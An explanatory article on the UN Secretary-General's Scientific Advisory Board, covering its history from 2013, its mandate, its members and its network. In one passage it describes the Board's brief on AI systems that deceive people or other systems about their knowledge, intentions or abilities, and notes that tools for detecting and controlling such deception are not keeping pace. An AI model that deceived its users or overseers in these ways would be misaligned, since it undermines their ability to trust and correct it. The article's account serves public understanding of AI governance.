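# The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board: founding, mandate, members and secretariat

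## From the first Scientific Advisory Board to the announcement of August 2023

The Scientific Advisory Board is a group of scientists and United Nations (UN) officials who advise the UN Secretary-General and his senior managers on breakthroughs in science and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, announced it on 3 August 2023. His predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, appointed the first board of that name in 2013, and the UN closed it in 2017. In 2021 Guterres promised to try to bring it back.

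The Secretary-General runs the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and speaks for the organisation. The Executive Office of the Secretary-General, a small part of the Secretariat, works directly for him in New York. The 193 member states, rather than the Secretary-General, govern the UN, above all through the General Assembly. University College London's department of science and public policy (UCL STEaPP, 2025) counts the Assembly among the most representative forums for negotiation between states. Specialised agencies such as UNESCO (education, science and culture), the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization have their own heads, budgets and governing bodies.

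Peter Gluckman, later president of the International Science Council, has explained that much UN policy starts with officials in New York or Geneva. Diplomats then have to agree to it on behalf of their states, in the Assembly or on executive boards. The agencies could draw on scientists in their own fields, but until 2013 no Secretary-General had his own scientific advisory board.

### The first Board

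The idea came out of work on sustainable development. In 2012 the High-level Panel on Global Sustainability, co-chaired by Presidents Tarja Halonen of Finland and Jacob Zuma of South Africa, gave Ban a report with 56 recommendations. Most of the report concerned economic policy and how to build social and environmental costs into it. Recommendation 51, quoted at the time by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2012), suggested that Ban consider either a chief scientific adviser or a board whose members had varied knowledge and experience. He chose a board, and in June 2012 he asked UNESCO to set it up and provide its secretariat, the staff who would run it from day to day.

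News of the board came out at Rio+20, the UN's conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. According to Physics Today's *New UN science board to advise secretary-general* (2012), nobody had yet settled who would pay for the board, what it would cost, or exactly how it would relate to the Secretary-General.

Accounts of the first Board give its founding date variously as 2013 and 2014, mostly because they pick different events:

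- On 24 September 2013 Ban announced his decision to establish it, at the first meeting of the UN's High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development.
- On 18 October 2013 the 26 names became public, as IISD (2013) reported from UNESCO. IDDRI, a French policy institute, gives the same day as the date of appointment.
- On 30 and 31 January 2014 the members met for the first time, in Berlin.

In the United Nations' *Remarks at Handover of Scientific Advisory Board Summary Report* (2016), Ban recalls asking Irina Bokova, then UNESCO's Director-General, to bring the members together in September 2014. They had already met by then, so he presumably meant 2013.

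Ban appointed 13 women and 13 men. They came from 25 nations, according to *S&T's new connection at the UN*, an article by TWAS, an academy of scientists that had four fellows on the board. Their fields ranged from basic science and engineering to ethics and economics. Members included Ahmed Zewail, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. All members served unpaid and in a personal capacity, for two years with the option of two more.

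Abdul Hamid Zakri, science adviser to Malaysia's prime minister and one of the Board's 26 members, told TWAS that scientists now had "a direct line to the Secretary-General". But that access went through UNESCO, since Bokova chaired the first Board and her agency housed its staff. *Revitalising Evidence-based Policy for the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030*, a review of international science partnerships, describes the members' independence as a key part of the first Board's added value. This fairly describes the members, but the chair was the serving head of a UN agency with a large stake in science policy.

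The first board focused on sustainable development throughout. Ban (2014), in *Secretary-General's remarks to Inaugural Meeting of his Scientific Advisory Board*, asked for ideas on a climate agreement due by the end of 2015, the final phase of the Millennium Development Goals (the UN's poverty targets for 2015), and the goals that would replace them. Members planned to meet twice a year and draft papers in small groups between meetings. They roughly kept to this plan, meeting five times between January 2014 and May 2016.

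At its third meeting, in Kuala Lumpur in May 2015, the board took up Ban's request to name its scientific concerns about "the future of people and the planet". IISD (2015) reported that the members worked through the answers in a Delphi study, in which experts give their views in successive rounds and rank the results. At the fifth meeting, in Trieste in May 2016, the board worked on finishing its advice. IISD (2016) listed the topics as climate risk, indigenous and local knowledge, the role of science in the new development goals, food security and health, and the future of scientific advice to the UN. The members agreed to present the climate problem as one of resilience and risk management.

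The board's members handed Ban their summary report, *The Future of Scientific Advice to the UN*, on 18 September 2016, a little over three months before he left office. According to IISD (2016), they wanted every country, including the poorest, to spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product on research, and the most advanced countries to spend at least 3%. Only 12 countries then spent more than 2.5%. The members also pointed out that nearly 25 years had passed between scientists' first warning about climate change and the Paris Agreement.

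Two of the recommendations concerned the first Board's own future. The members asked for a well-resourced secretariat and for a focal point inside the Secretary-General's office to improve communication with the rest of the UN. The request for a focal point suggests that the arrangement through UNESCO had left them further from Ban's office than Zakri had hoped.

The first Board's influence is hard to judge. Ban thanked the members warmly and said their advice had helped him, the UN system and member states understand sustainability better, but he named no decision that it had changed.

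### The closure in 2017

Guterres took office on 1 January 2017. On 8 March, two members of the first Board, Avery and Ivanova (2017), wrote in *The UN Needs Science Advice Now More Than Ever* that he had been silent on its future. They urged him to keep the Board and to strengthen both its role and its work with UN agencies. (Susan Avery led the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States when Ban appointed her.) They argued that policy made without science usually misses its goals, and that each failure lowers confidence in the next policy. They added that science cut off from policy can be "scattered and even futile".

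The members who defended the first Board argued mostly for scientific advice in general. Their argument leaves open whether a board of 26 unpaid scientists with a secretariat at UNESCO was a good way to get it. As evidence of the Board's worth, they pointed to its output, which ranged from papers on the "data revolution" to the Delphi study.

Their article also helps explain why member counts differ between sources. The first Board began with 26 members, but one withdrawal and one death had reduced it to 24 by March 2017. IISD's unexplained figure of 25 in September 2016 may date from between the two losses. Later reports of a 26-member board use the number Ban appointed.

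In September 2017, Research Professional News reported that the UN had "quietly decided" to shut the first Board down after almost a year of uncertainty. Guterres's spokesman, Mathias Gillmann, passed on the Secretary-General's gratitude to the members and told the outlet that Guterres would explore setting up a new panel that reflected his own priorities. The reported statement contained no criticism of the first Board's work.

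The timing may be less dramatic than "quietly" suggests, because members appointed in October 2013 for two years, with one renewal, would have finished their second term in October 2017. Guterres would have had to make new appointments within weeks to keep the Board going, and he chose not to. Nothing replaced it for almost six years. A year into the gap, Gluckman was arguing that researchers needed a route into UN policymaking.

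### The promise to re-establish it

Guterres made the promise in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report to the General Assembly that also covered vaccines, disinformation, future generations and UN reform. The report responded to a request from member states in 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, for recommendations on how to meet current and future challenges. It is dated 5 August 2021, but United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Announces Membership of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* says it was released in September 2021, so both months appear in later accounts.

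Guterres's report mentions the Board in half a sentence of paragraph 117. The paragraph opens with what the UN can add in a world of many overlapping networks. One of its primary roles, Guterres wrote, is to be "a source of reliable data and evidence", giving the public verified information about risks and opportunities. To strengthen that role, he wrote, "I will seek to re-establish the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board". In the rest of the sentence he planned to link the UN's scattered knowledge centres better, and in the next he said he wanted fewer and more coherent reports each year.

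This is a modest commitment and an odd fit for its stated reason. Guterres promised to "seek" to re-establish the Board and set no date. He did not say who would sit on it, what it would study, or why he was reviving something his office had closed four years earlier. It is also not obvious that a board of eminent scientists makes an organisation a better source of data, a job more natural for statisticians and the agencies that collect the numbers. The paragraph does not mention AI or other new technologies, which dominated the announcement two years later.

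Guterres treated the Board as his to create. In the report, he listed it among the things that the Secretariat and the UN system would do themselves, and he separately listed ideas for member states to consider, such as a new use for the dormant Trusteeship Council. The General Assembly supported the report as a whole in resolution 76/6, which the United Nations (2025) cites in the Board's terms of reference.

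### Two years of waiting

Scientists' organisations and journals soon pressed the UN to act. In December 2021 *Nature* published *The UN must get on with appointing its new science board* (2021). In May 2022 the International Science Council, by then led by Gluckman, published a report on the after-effects of COVID-19 and called on the UN to establish a new science advisory board. *UN advised to set up advisory board to help curtail COVID impact* (Coade, 2022) described the purpose as coordination across sectors in future global emergencies, which is quite different from the focus on data and evidence in paragraph 117.

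Meanwhile, Csaba Kőrösi, the Hungarian diplomat who presided over the General Assembly in 2022–23, had made science a theme of his year and organised scientific briefings for delegates. At the second briefing, on 12 April 2023, Belgium, India and South Africa launched the Group of Friends on Science for Action. In UN usage, a "group of friends" is an informal club of states with a shared interest, and any state could join this one.

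The Permanent Missions to the UN of the group's three founders, Belgium, India and South Africa, set out its aims in *Official Launch of the Group of Friends on Science for Action* (2023). Countries would compare how they use science in their own decisions, and diplomats could meet scientists informally to discuss questions under negotiation in New York. The International Science Council, which supported the initiative, hoped the group would give it a way to mobilise researchers on the topics that states had asked about.

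Nothing in the record supports reading the Group as a push towards the Board. The founders quoted *Our Common Agenda* and promised to work with the Executive Office, but they did not mention the Board, which Guterres had promised some 20 months before. The Group also serves diplomats negotiating in the Assembly, while the Board serves the Secretary-General and his managers. When IISD covered the Board's creation that August, it listed the Group among recent highlights in the recognition of science at the UN but drew no causal link between the two.

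By June the subject had moved to AI. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, recorded in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, a reporter asked Guterres whether the UN should use its convening power on AI at once, given recent warnings from leading scientists. He replied that a summit needed serious work beforehand and that he would appoint a scientific advisory board "in the next few days". It would include two outside experts on AI and the chief scientists of UN agencies, and he named UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union in particular. A separate high-level advisory body on AI would follow in the autumn. He also mentioned that the chief executive of OpenAI had recently joined a meeting of his Senior Management Group, the regular gathering of the UN's top officials. Guterres presented AI as the reason for the Board, though this does not prove that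 it was why the Board was finally created.

### The announcement of 3 August 2023

The announcement took more than seven weeks rather than a few days. On 3 August 2023, the United Nations' press release *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board for Independent Advice* (2023) announced "the creation of a new Scientific Advisory Board". The board was to keep UN leaders informed about scientific and technological breakthroughs and suggest how the world could gain from them while limiting the dangers. Its members would be seven eminent scholars, the chief scientists of UN bodies, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology and the rector of the United Nations University, with a network of scientific institutions around them. The members included the two promised AI experts. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board*, published the same day,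 did not include the International Telecommunication Union in its list of chief scientists.

Guterres said that scientific progress could help with the UN's development goals but was also raising "ethical, legal and political concerns that require multilateral solutions". He added that the Board would strengthen the UN "as a reliable source of data and evidence", which repeats almost word for word the reason given in paragraph 117.

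Two of the new members also commented. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, said he looked forward to "raising the voice for science-based policy and decision-making". Ismahane Elouafi, chief scientist of the Food and Agriculture Organization, said she expected the Board to help the UN deal with the moral, social and political dilemmas that rapid progress creates.

The August 2023 release no longer used the word "re-establish", and it mentioned neither Ban's board nor the promise of 2021. The UN later linked the Board to that promise again. The Board's home page reprints Guterres's statement with the added opening "As set forth in Our Common Agenda", and a 2024 brief on trust in science describes the appointment as "fulfilling a commitment" made in that report (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2024).

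The Board announced in August 2023 could reasonably be called either new or re-established. It kept the first Board's name and the basic idea of unpaid scientists advising the Secretary-General. But Ban had picked 26 people to advise on sustainable development and left UNESCO to run the first Board. Guterres picked seven people from outside the UN, added an equal number of UN officials, asked them to advise on emerging technology and put the secretariat in his own Executive Office. This is closer to the new panel his spokesman described in 2017, which would reflect the Secretary-General's own priorities, than to the re-establishment Guterres promised in 2021.

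## The Board's authority and what it is asked to do

At the UN, "mandate" can mean the authority a body rests on or the task it is given. The Board's terms of reference, a two-page document that sets out its mission, functions and rules, mostly describe its task. They cover its authority in half a sentence, which overstates the part that member states played.

### Where the authority comes from

Member states had approved neither the Board nor the plan for it, although a reader of the terms of reference would naturally conclude that they had. In that document, the United Nations describes the Board as "empowered by broad General Assembly support" for *Our Common Agenda* and cites resolution 76/6.

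The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the report of the Secretary-General entitled "Our Common Agenda"* (2021), has three operative paragraphs. The Assembly welcomed Guterres's report "as a basis for further consideration by Member States". It asked him to keep states informed and to consult them, the UN system and other partners on his proposals. It also called on its President to start a process in which all states could consider the proposals together. The resolution does not mention the Board or scientific advice.

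This caution came out of negotiation. An earlier draft from Denmark, Fiji, Georgia, Mexico, Qatar, Rwanda, Singapore and Sweden asked the Secretary-General to "initiate follow-up action", including through consultations. In the final text, as IISD reported, the Assembly asked him only to inform states and to consult them on his proposals for such action. The negotiators also dropped a phrase that told him to act "within existing mandates", but this gave him little extra freedom because the Assembly was no longer asking him to act.

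Governments broadly supported a decision to keep talking. According to IISD, 126 governments tabled the final draft, another 40 joined as sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 15 November 2021. In the debate, Pakistan hoped that states would be able to consider and decide on each proposal, Cuba wanted the process to take in every member's views, and Belarus asked for "transparent, unhurried" negotiations. All three spoke as if the report's 90 proposals and recommendations were still undecided.

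The claim in the terms of reference is unnecessary as well as overstated, because a Secretary-General needs no resolution to ask scientists for advice. The consensus could still count as political cover for a step that Guterres was free to take anyway, since he had treated the Board as his to create. Other UN texts are plainer. On a page about the fund that supports the Board's work, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) writes that "the Secretary-General established" the Board.

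A later Secretary-General can therefore end the Board without asking the Assembly, as Guterres did with the first Board in 2017. People who work on scientific advice at the UN seem to understand this. *Strengthening Science Advice in the UN General Assembly* reports on interviews that Schmidt, Al Otaibi and colleagues carried out as master's students for the International Science Council. Several interviewees regarded the Board mainly as an initiative specific to the Secretary-General.

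Guterres created the Board without a resolution. This avoided bargaining with governments over its work, but left it without protection from the next Secretary-General. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a resolution gives an advisory body continuity by protecting it from changes of leadership. But governments that authorise a body tend to want a say in its work. The UN's Global Sustainable Development Report began as a neutral synthesis of existing assessments and came under tighter government oversight in 2015. This may have made the report more useful to diplomats, but it arguably weakened the original purpose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a more encouraging case. Governments approve the outlines and summaries of its reports, but scientists write the reports independently, and several interviewees praised this arrangement.

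### The task in the terms of reference

The United Nations gives the Board three objectives: to bring emerging scientific breakthroughs to the attention of the Secretary-General and his senior management team, to help UN leaders draw attention to the ethical, social, technical and political issues that fast-moving science raises, and to support the UN in promoting science-based policy and decision-making. The first is ordinary advice, but the other two are closer to advocacy and are worded loosely enough to cover almost any public activity.

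The functions are more specific:

- **Rapid advice.** Members advise the Secretary-General and senior managers quickly on emerging issues.
- **Implications of emerging topics.** The Board has "opportunities to brief" the same people on trends, risks and benefits. It draws on its members and on the network institutions, the 11 scientific organisations associated with it.
- **Areas the UN does not cover.** "With direction from" the Secretary-General, the Board advises on critical areas where science meets technology, ethics, governance and sustainable development, and which the UN system does not currently address.

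The Board is therefore meant to work on neglected areas under the Secretary-General's direction, and only when nobody else at the UN is handling the subject. The Board's home page repeats the list of fields almost word for word but omits both conditions. The Board's practice seems closer to the home page description. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), one of the network institutions, lists briefs on deep-sea mining, small nuclear reactors and tipping points in the Earth's climate. The International Seabed Authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the IPCC already work on these subjects. The briefs break no rule, because the Board may also brief on emerging topics that other UN bodies cover, so gaps in the UN's coverage do not reliably show what it will study.

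The documents differ slightly on who picks the topics. Under the terms of reference, the Board's two co-chairs set its priorities with the Secretary-General. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page, the members set priorities for the briefs "based on the advice of the Secretary-General". He has strong influence in both cases. It is not clear what would happen if he and the members disagreed.

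The Board's advice is not binding, which is normal for an advisory body. More unusually, its mandate does not require the Secretary-General to respond to the advice, or the Board to publish it or report to member states. Outsiders may therefore never learn that the Board gave a piece of advice, let alone whether anyone followed it.

AI is also missing from the text, although in June 2023 Guterres had presented it as the reason for the Board. It was instead chosen as one of the initial priorities, alongside biotechnology and climate change, according to *UN Secretary General's Science Advisory Board and Network*, a description by the International Network for Government Science Advice. Because the text is worded generally, the Board has been able to move on to topics such as neurotechnology and ageing without new rules, and a future Secretary-General could drop AI without amending it.

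The Board's terms of reference were probably written in 2023, although the UN posted them, undated, in January 2025. The drafters used the future tense throughout, referred to "a number of" outside scientists when the August 2023 announcement already gave seven, and expected the secretariat to "develop and manage the Board website". The opening also closely matches United Nations University's announcement that August, which included the phrase "complex ethical, social, technical and political risks". The page layout is the same as in the United Nations press release of 3 August. The UN may have edited the text later, but it is probably a founding plan, and so better evidence of what the UN intended than of how the Board now works.

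### Four tests of the mandate

The terms of reference give the Secretary-General two ways to get advice on an urgent question, perhaps about a new pathogen or a newly released AI system. A small group of members and network experts can meet to answer a specific question, and he can call the Board together online. Quick advice is less likely to reflect a broad range of views. One person whom Schmidt and colleagues interviewed, talking about diplomats' requests for evidence, said that "even two weeks is an enormous undertaking for the scientific community" if the answer is to be representative. Three members on a call could respond in an afternoon, but he would get the views of only three eminent people. A good private answer might also leave no public trace, which makes this function the hardest to assess.

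The Board can more easily give a warning that nobody asked for, because it can brief on emerging trends without waiting for direction. The network institutions support this through horizon scanning, a yearly search for developments that may soon matter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists to assess where new science was most likely to affect the UN's priorities. The Board's brief on mirror life is another example of this mandate's usefulness. Mirror life would be a self-replicating organism built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, and it might evade natural defences. The Board wants international guardrails in place well before anyone can make such an organism. It is unclear whether the members or Guterres first suggested the subject, so the warning may not have been entirely unrequested.

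The mandate gives governments no way to ask the Board for advice. In its press release of August 2023, the UN referred to the "collective benefit of all Member States", but a state can benefit from the Board's work without having access to the Board. One of Schmidt and colleagues' interviewees described it as closed to member states. A government could ask the Secretary-General to pass on a question, but he could decline.

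It would more likely use other channels. Espey and Casarin (2024), in *Strengthening Science Advisory Processes within the UN General Assembly*, counted four that fed evidence directly into the Assembly as of 2023: papers from UN agencies and support teams, states' own science advisers, occasional events held by the Assembly's President or the Secretary-General's office, and statements from the "Major Groups" that represent scientists and other parts of society. They called all four "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubted that they gave states consistent, good-quality information. The Board was never meant to fix this, and an interviewee in the Schmidt study counted it as part of the problem, as one more advisory body in a system with too many uncoordinated efforts.

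Governments can, however, read what the Board publishes. It has issued a series of science briefs, each a short paper on one emerging topic, and by June 2026 it had launched a podcast, *Science Forward*. The United Nations expects members and network institutions to keep the Board's discussions and documents confidential. Members may talk to the media, but only for themselves unless the UN or the Board specifically asks otherwise.

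The two are compatible if the rule protects deliberations and drafts but leaves the Board free to release finished work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models*, published on 13 June 2025, seems to have been handled this way. The brief concerns ways to check what developers and states claim about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so as to lower the risk of an AI arms race. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Alumni Maral Dadvar contributed to UN Policy Paper* describes the expert roundtable behind the brief, so the Board evidently does not treat the existence of such meetings as secret. A disclaimer presents the brief as the Board's "independent assessment" and not necessarily the UN's view, which lets the Board speak in public without committing Guterres to anything.

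The brief also reached readers outside his office. The International Telecommunication Union cited it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though a footnote is weak evidence of influence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, published on 19 March 2026, is likewise meant for governments and researchers as well as the Secretary-General. It covers AI systems that mislead people or other systems about what they know, intend or can do, and it warns that the tools for detecting and controlling such behaviour are not keeping pace. This public warning fits the objective of drawing attention to issues much better than it fits any of the three functions, which all concern advice to UN leaders.

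The Board has stretched its mandate furthest in its work on public trust. In September 2024, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Trust in Science* (2024) urged the UN and affiliated institutions to support local science forums, public repositories of research, science literacy programmes and annual surveys of trust. It also asked them to establish international scientific panels on AI and other disruptive technologies. Five months later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025) added the forums, repositories, surveys and literacy programmes to its own workplan for the year, along with "support for international scientific panels". The objective of promoting science-based policy barely covers this work, which is very different from giving the Secretary-General rapid advice. A board of unpaid members with a small secretariat may struggle to do both well.

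### The Board beside the UN's AI bodies

Since 2023, the UN has created two other expert bodies that deal only with AI. Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, less than three months after he announced the Board. The General Assembly later created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI Panel).

| | The Board | High-level Advisory Body on AI | AI Panel |
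|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Guterres | Guterres | General Assembly |
| Members | 14 | 39 | 40 |
| Subject | Breakthroughs across the sciences | International governance of AI | Scientific evidence on AI and its effects |
| Main audience | Secretary-General and senior managers | States preparing the 2024 Summit of the Future | States at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The Advisory Body drew its members from governments, companies, civil society and universities. According to IISD, Guterres wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023 on how to govern AI internationally, how to reach a shared understanding of its risks, and what would help countries benefit from AI. These would feed into talks on the Global Digital Compact, a proposed agreement between states. The Advisory Body was also to consult the Board on how to harness AI "for the good of all", though the Board's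 own terms of reference do not require it to give this advice.

The AI Panel is closer to the Board because its work is scientific. Guterres told the Panel's first meeting in 2026 that its work was scientific, while the Advisory Body's had been "policy-oriented" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). He described the Panel's mandate as intentionally broad, running from the most advanced systems to effects already visible in societies and economies. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the Panel's ambition to the IPCC's role on climate change. The Panel presented a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) lists its findings in seven areas, including security, the economy and human rights.

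The Board had asked for a panel like the AI Panel in its statement on trust, but there is little evidence that this request led to the Panel's creation. Guterres credited the Advisory Body with recommending the Panel and did not mention the Board.

The Panel also narrows what the Board can usefully add on AI, because states now have a larger body that assesses the evidence for them in public, under the Assembly's authority. The Board can still advise the Secretary-General privately and write short papers on single problems. Its *AI Deception* came out a month after Guterres said the Assembly had confirmed the Panel's members. Two people have roles in both bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a member of the Board, co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Amandeep Gill, who joined the Board as technology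 envoy, coordinates the Panel's secretariat. These ties should make it easier to avoid duplication, though no published rule divides the subject between the two bodies.

### After Guterres

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the UN had not chosen his successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains that a candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. In the 10th poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her.

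The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026). Some diplomats speculate that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker while the search continues, perhaps with new candidates (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

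At a debate in Geneva on 9 June, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the incoming president of the International Science Council, asked the candidates for Secretary-General how they would make science's role in the UN "stronger, more structural, in particular more equitable" (Chikumbi, 2026, *The next U.N. leader may need to be a science diplomat*). The question was about science at the UN in general, so a candidate could answer it well by promising the Assembly its own advisory body and letting the Board end.

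The UN appears not to have announced a decision on the Board. In late November, the Board's home page still carried Guterres's promise of advice "to me and my senior management team", and the UN University's Centre for Policy Research still listed its project to support the Board as active.

The Board could well continue after the Secretary-General leaves office. It has no end date in its terms of reference, and its ordinary members have no set term, unlike members of the first Board. It can therefore carry on under a caretaker until somebody decides otherwise. A new Secretary-General could, without a vote, keep it, change its membership and priorities, or close it. The AI Panel is more secure because the Assembly created it, so a new Secretary-General could not abolish it alone.

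## Who sits on the Board and how they were chosen

Guterres chose the Board's seven external members as individuals. The seven UN members hold their seats because of their jobs, five of them as chief scientists of UN bodies. The network institutions contribute expertise and contacts. The terms of reference state that the Board "will comprise" these networks as well as the people, but the UN leaves the networks out when it counts members, and in practice they are partners.

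### The external members of 2023

United Nations University published the seven founding names and their posts on the day of the announcement.

| Member | Field | Institution | Country of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI | Mila and Université de Montréal | Canada |
| Sandra Díaz | Ecology | CONICET (the national research council) and Universidad Nacional de Córdoba | Argentina |
| Saleemul Huq | Climate change and development | Independent University Bangladesh | Bangladesh |
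| Fei-Fei Li | AI | Stanford University | United States |
| Alan Lightman | Physics and the humanities | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States |
| Thuli Madonsela | Law | Stellenbosch University | South Africa |
| Thomas Südhof | Molecular and cellular physiology | Stanford University | United States |

In June 2023, Guterres promised two places to AI experts, and Bengio and Li filled them. Huq and Díaz covered climate and ecosystems, and Südhof, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, covered biology. A February 2025 overview by the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists its independent scientists' fields as climate, biotechnology and AI, which roughly describes these five but not Lightman, a physicist who teaches in the humanities, or Madonsela, a lawyer. Those two presumably joined for the ethical and political side of the mandate.

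The seven scientists were split as evenly as possible by gender, with three women and four men, but less evenly by geography. Three worked in the United States and one in Canada. The other three worked in Argentina, Bangladesh and South Africa, which gave developing countries a real presence, but nobody worked in Europe or East Asia. With only seven places, some regions had to be left out, though that does not explain why two of the scientists came from the same Californian university. The first Board was large enough to cover far more countries.

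The UN's claims about the Board's diversity were fairly modest. The World Meteorological Organization's news item on the launch (WMO, 2023) mentioned "inclusive representation" but not gender balance. The Board's 2025 overview attributes its "diverse representation" to the network institutions rather than to the members. The Board could have claimed more on gender, since by then it had eight women and six men.

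### The selection

The UN has published very little about how Guterres found the external members. In the terms of reference, the UN asks only that they be "eminent". The document contains no other criteria, call for nominations or length of term, and it does not name anyone responsible for proposing candidates. On its *Board Members* page, the UN adds that the scientists have "a track record in applying their expertise, including in the humanities", but this describes people Guterres had already picked. The August 2023 announcement does not explain the choice either.

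Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), joined the Board after its founding. In Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board*, she told an interviewer that she was "pleasantly surprised" to learn of her appointment. This is weak evidence that she was invited rather than having applied, since people also say such things about posts they applied for.

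The UN chose the AI Panel's members differently. Guterres opened a public call for candidates in October 2025 and recommended 40 people on 4 February 2026, as IISD reported. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so about one in 65 succeeded. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The Assembly then appointed the 40 for a fixed three-year term.

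This process was more open and more political. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained after raising a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

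Guterres avoided all of this with the Board. A private process is also quicker, and it is a normal way for a leader to choose personal advisers, whom he needs to trust. But outsiders cannot tell whether the seven names came from a wide search or from the contacts of a few officials. The AI Panel's process was not fully transparent either, since outsiders could not see how the reviewers got from 2,600 names to 40. But its public call at least allowed scientists unknown to UN officials in New York to apply.

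### Rules for members and co-chairs

Members serve in a personal capacity and without pay, but the UN covers their travel and daily expenses. All seven founding external members had university posts, which probably made unpaid work easier to accept.

Under the terms of reference, members must declare "any potential conflict of interest" related to a deliberation. The United Nations does not say there whether a member with a conflict should leave the discussion, nor does it promise to publish the declarations. On AI, an expert opinion can be hard to separate from an interest. For example, Anandkumar told Caltech that regulation should not get in the way of open-source innovation, and also mentioned that her team had released its own weather model as open source. This is not improper, and her experience is a good reason to want her opinion, but readers of the Board's advice cannot know what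 she or any other member has declared.

Under the terms of reference, the two co-chairs are supposed to be Board members who serve for one year and can be "re-elected". That word suggests a vote by the members, but the terms set out no procedure. They also do not reserve either place for an external member, so two UN officials could in principle lead the Board.

It is unclear whether anyone has ever served as co-chair of the Board. The Board identifies no co-chairs in its February 2025 list of members. The United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report*, which covers the Board's activities in 2025, does not mention the posts and credits the secretariat with much of the organising. It would be odd for the UN to give co-chairs so little publicity if it had them. If the posts are empty, the members have no leader of their own when they discuss priorities with the Secretary-General.

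### Changes since 2023

Huq, a specialist in how poor countries adapt to climate change, died in October 2023, less than three months after the announcement. By February 2025 the external members included Asha de Vos, an ocean scientist who founded the marine conservation organisation Oceanswell and has a research post at the University of Western Australia. Her arrival brought the external group back to seven.

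The UN seats have changed hands more often, because they go with posts in the agencies:

- **Food and Agriculture Organization.** Ismahane Elouafi held the seat at the founding. Beth Crawford, the acting chief scientist, had it by February 2025.
- **World Meteorological Organization.** Jürg Luterbacher came first, then Ko Barrett, and the United Nations has since listed Véronique Bouchet.
- **UN Environment Programme.** Andrea Hinwood was the member in February 2025. Åsa Persson became the agency's chief scientist on 12 October 2026, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Åsa Persson steps down from the European Scientific Advisory Board*, and should therefore have inherited the seat.

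The phrase "chief scientists" is slightly imprecise, because the agencies seem to have some freedom in whom they send. Barrett was the meteorological agency's deputy secretary-general, and UNESCO's member in 2025, Lidia Brito, was its assistant director-general for natural sciences.

At least two external members have joined since the February 2025 list. One is Anandkumar, who invented neural operators, an AI method for modelling physical systems such as the weather. The other is Abdoulaye Djimdé, a malaria researcher from Mali. HEJNU's *African Scientific Leadership Gains Global Voice as Prof. Abdoulaye Djimdé Joins UN* (2026) reported his appointment on 11 March. His research helped to identify genetic markers of resistance to the drug chloroquine, and HEJNU credits it with informing treatment policies across Africa. He is the external group's first specialist in infectious disease. Anandkumar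 is its third AI researcher and its fourth member working in the United States.

These arrivals probably explain why the United Nations gives two totals in its account of 2025. The summary gives 15 members, eight of them external, while the list of outputs gives 14. The lower figure matches the February 2025 list and is out of date. The higher one probably includes Anandkumar, since Caltech described the Board as having 15 members when she joined. Adding Djimdé would make 16 members, nine of them external, provided that nobody has left. That is the best estimate from the known appointments, although the latest total in a UN document is 15.

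### The network institutions

The network has had the same 11 institutions since at least February 2025:

- **General scientific bodies:** the International Science Council, the InterAcademy Partnership (a network of science academies) and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics.
- **Bodies for particular groups of researchers:** TWAS, the Global Young Academy, the Organization for Women in Science for the Developing World, and the Social Science Research Council.
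- **Bodies that connect research with policy or the public:** the International Network for Government Science Advice, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, Southern Voice (a network of think tanks) and the World Federation of Science Journalists.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the network's institutions represent more than 100,000 working scientists, while UNDP puts the figure at over 200,000. Neither explains how it counted them. The difference matters little, because nearly all of these scientists will never hear from the Board.

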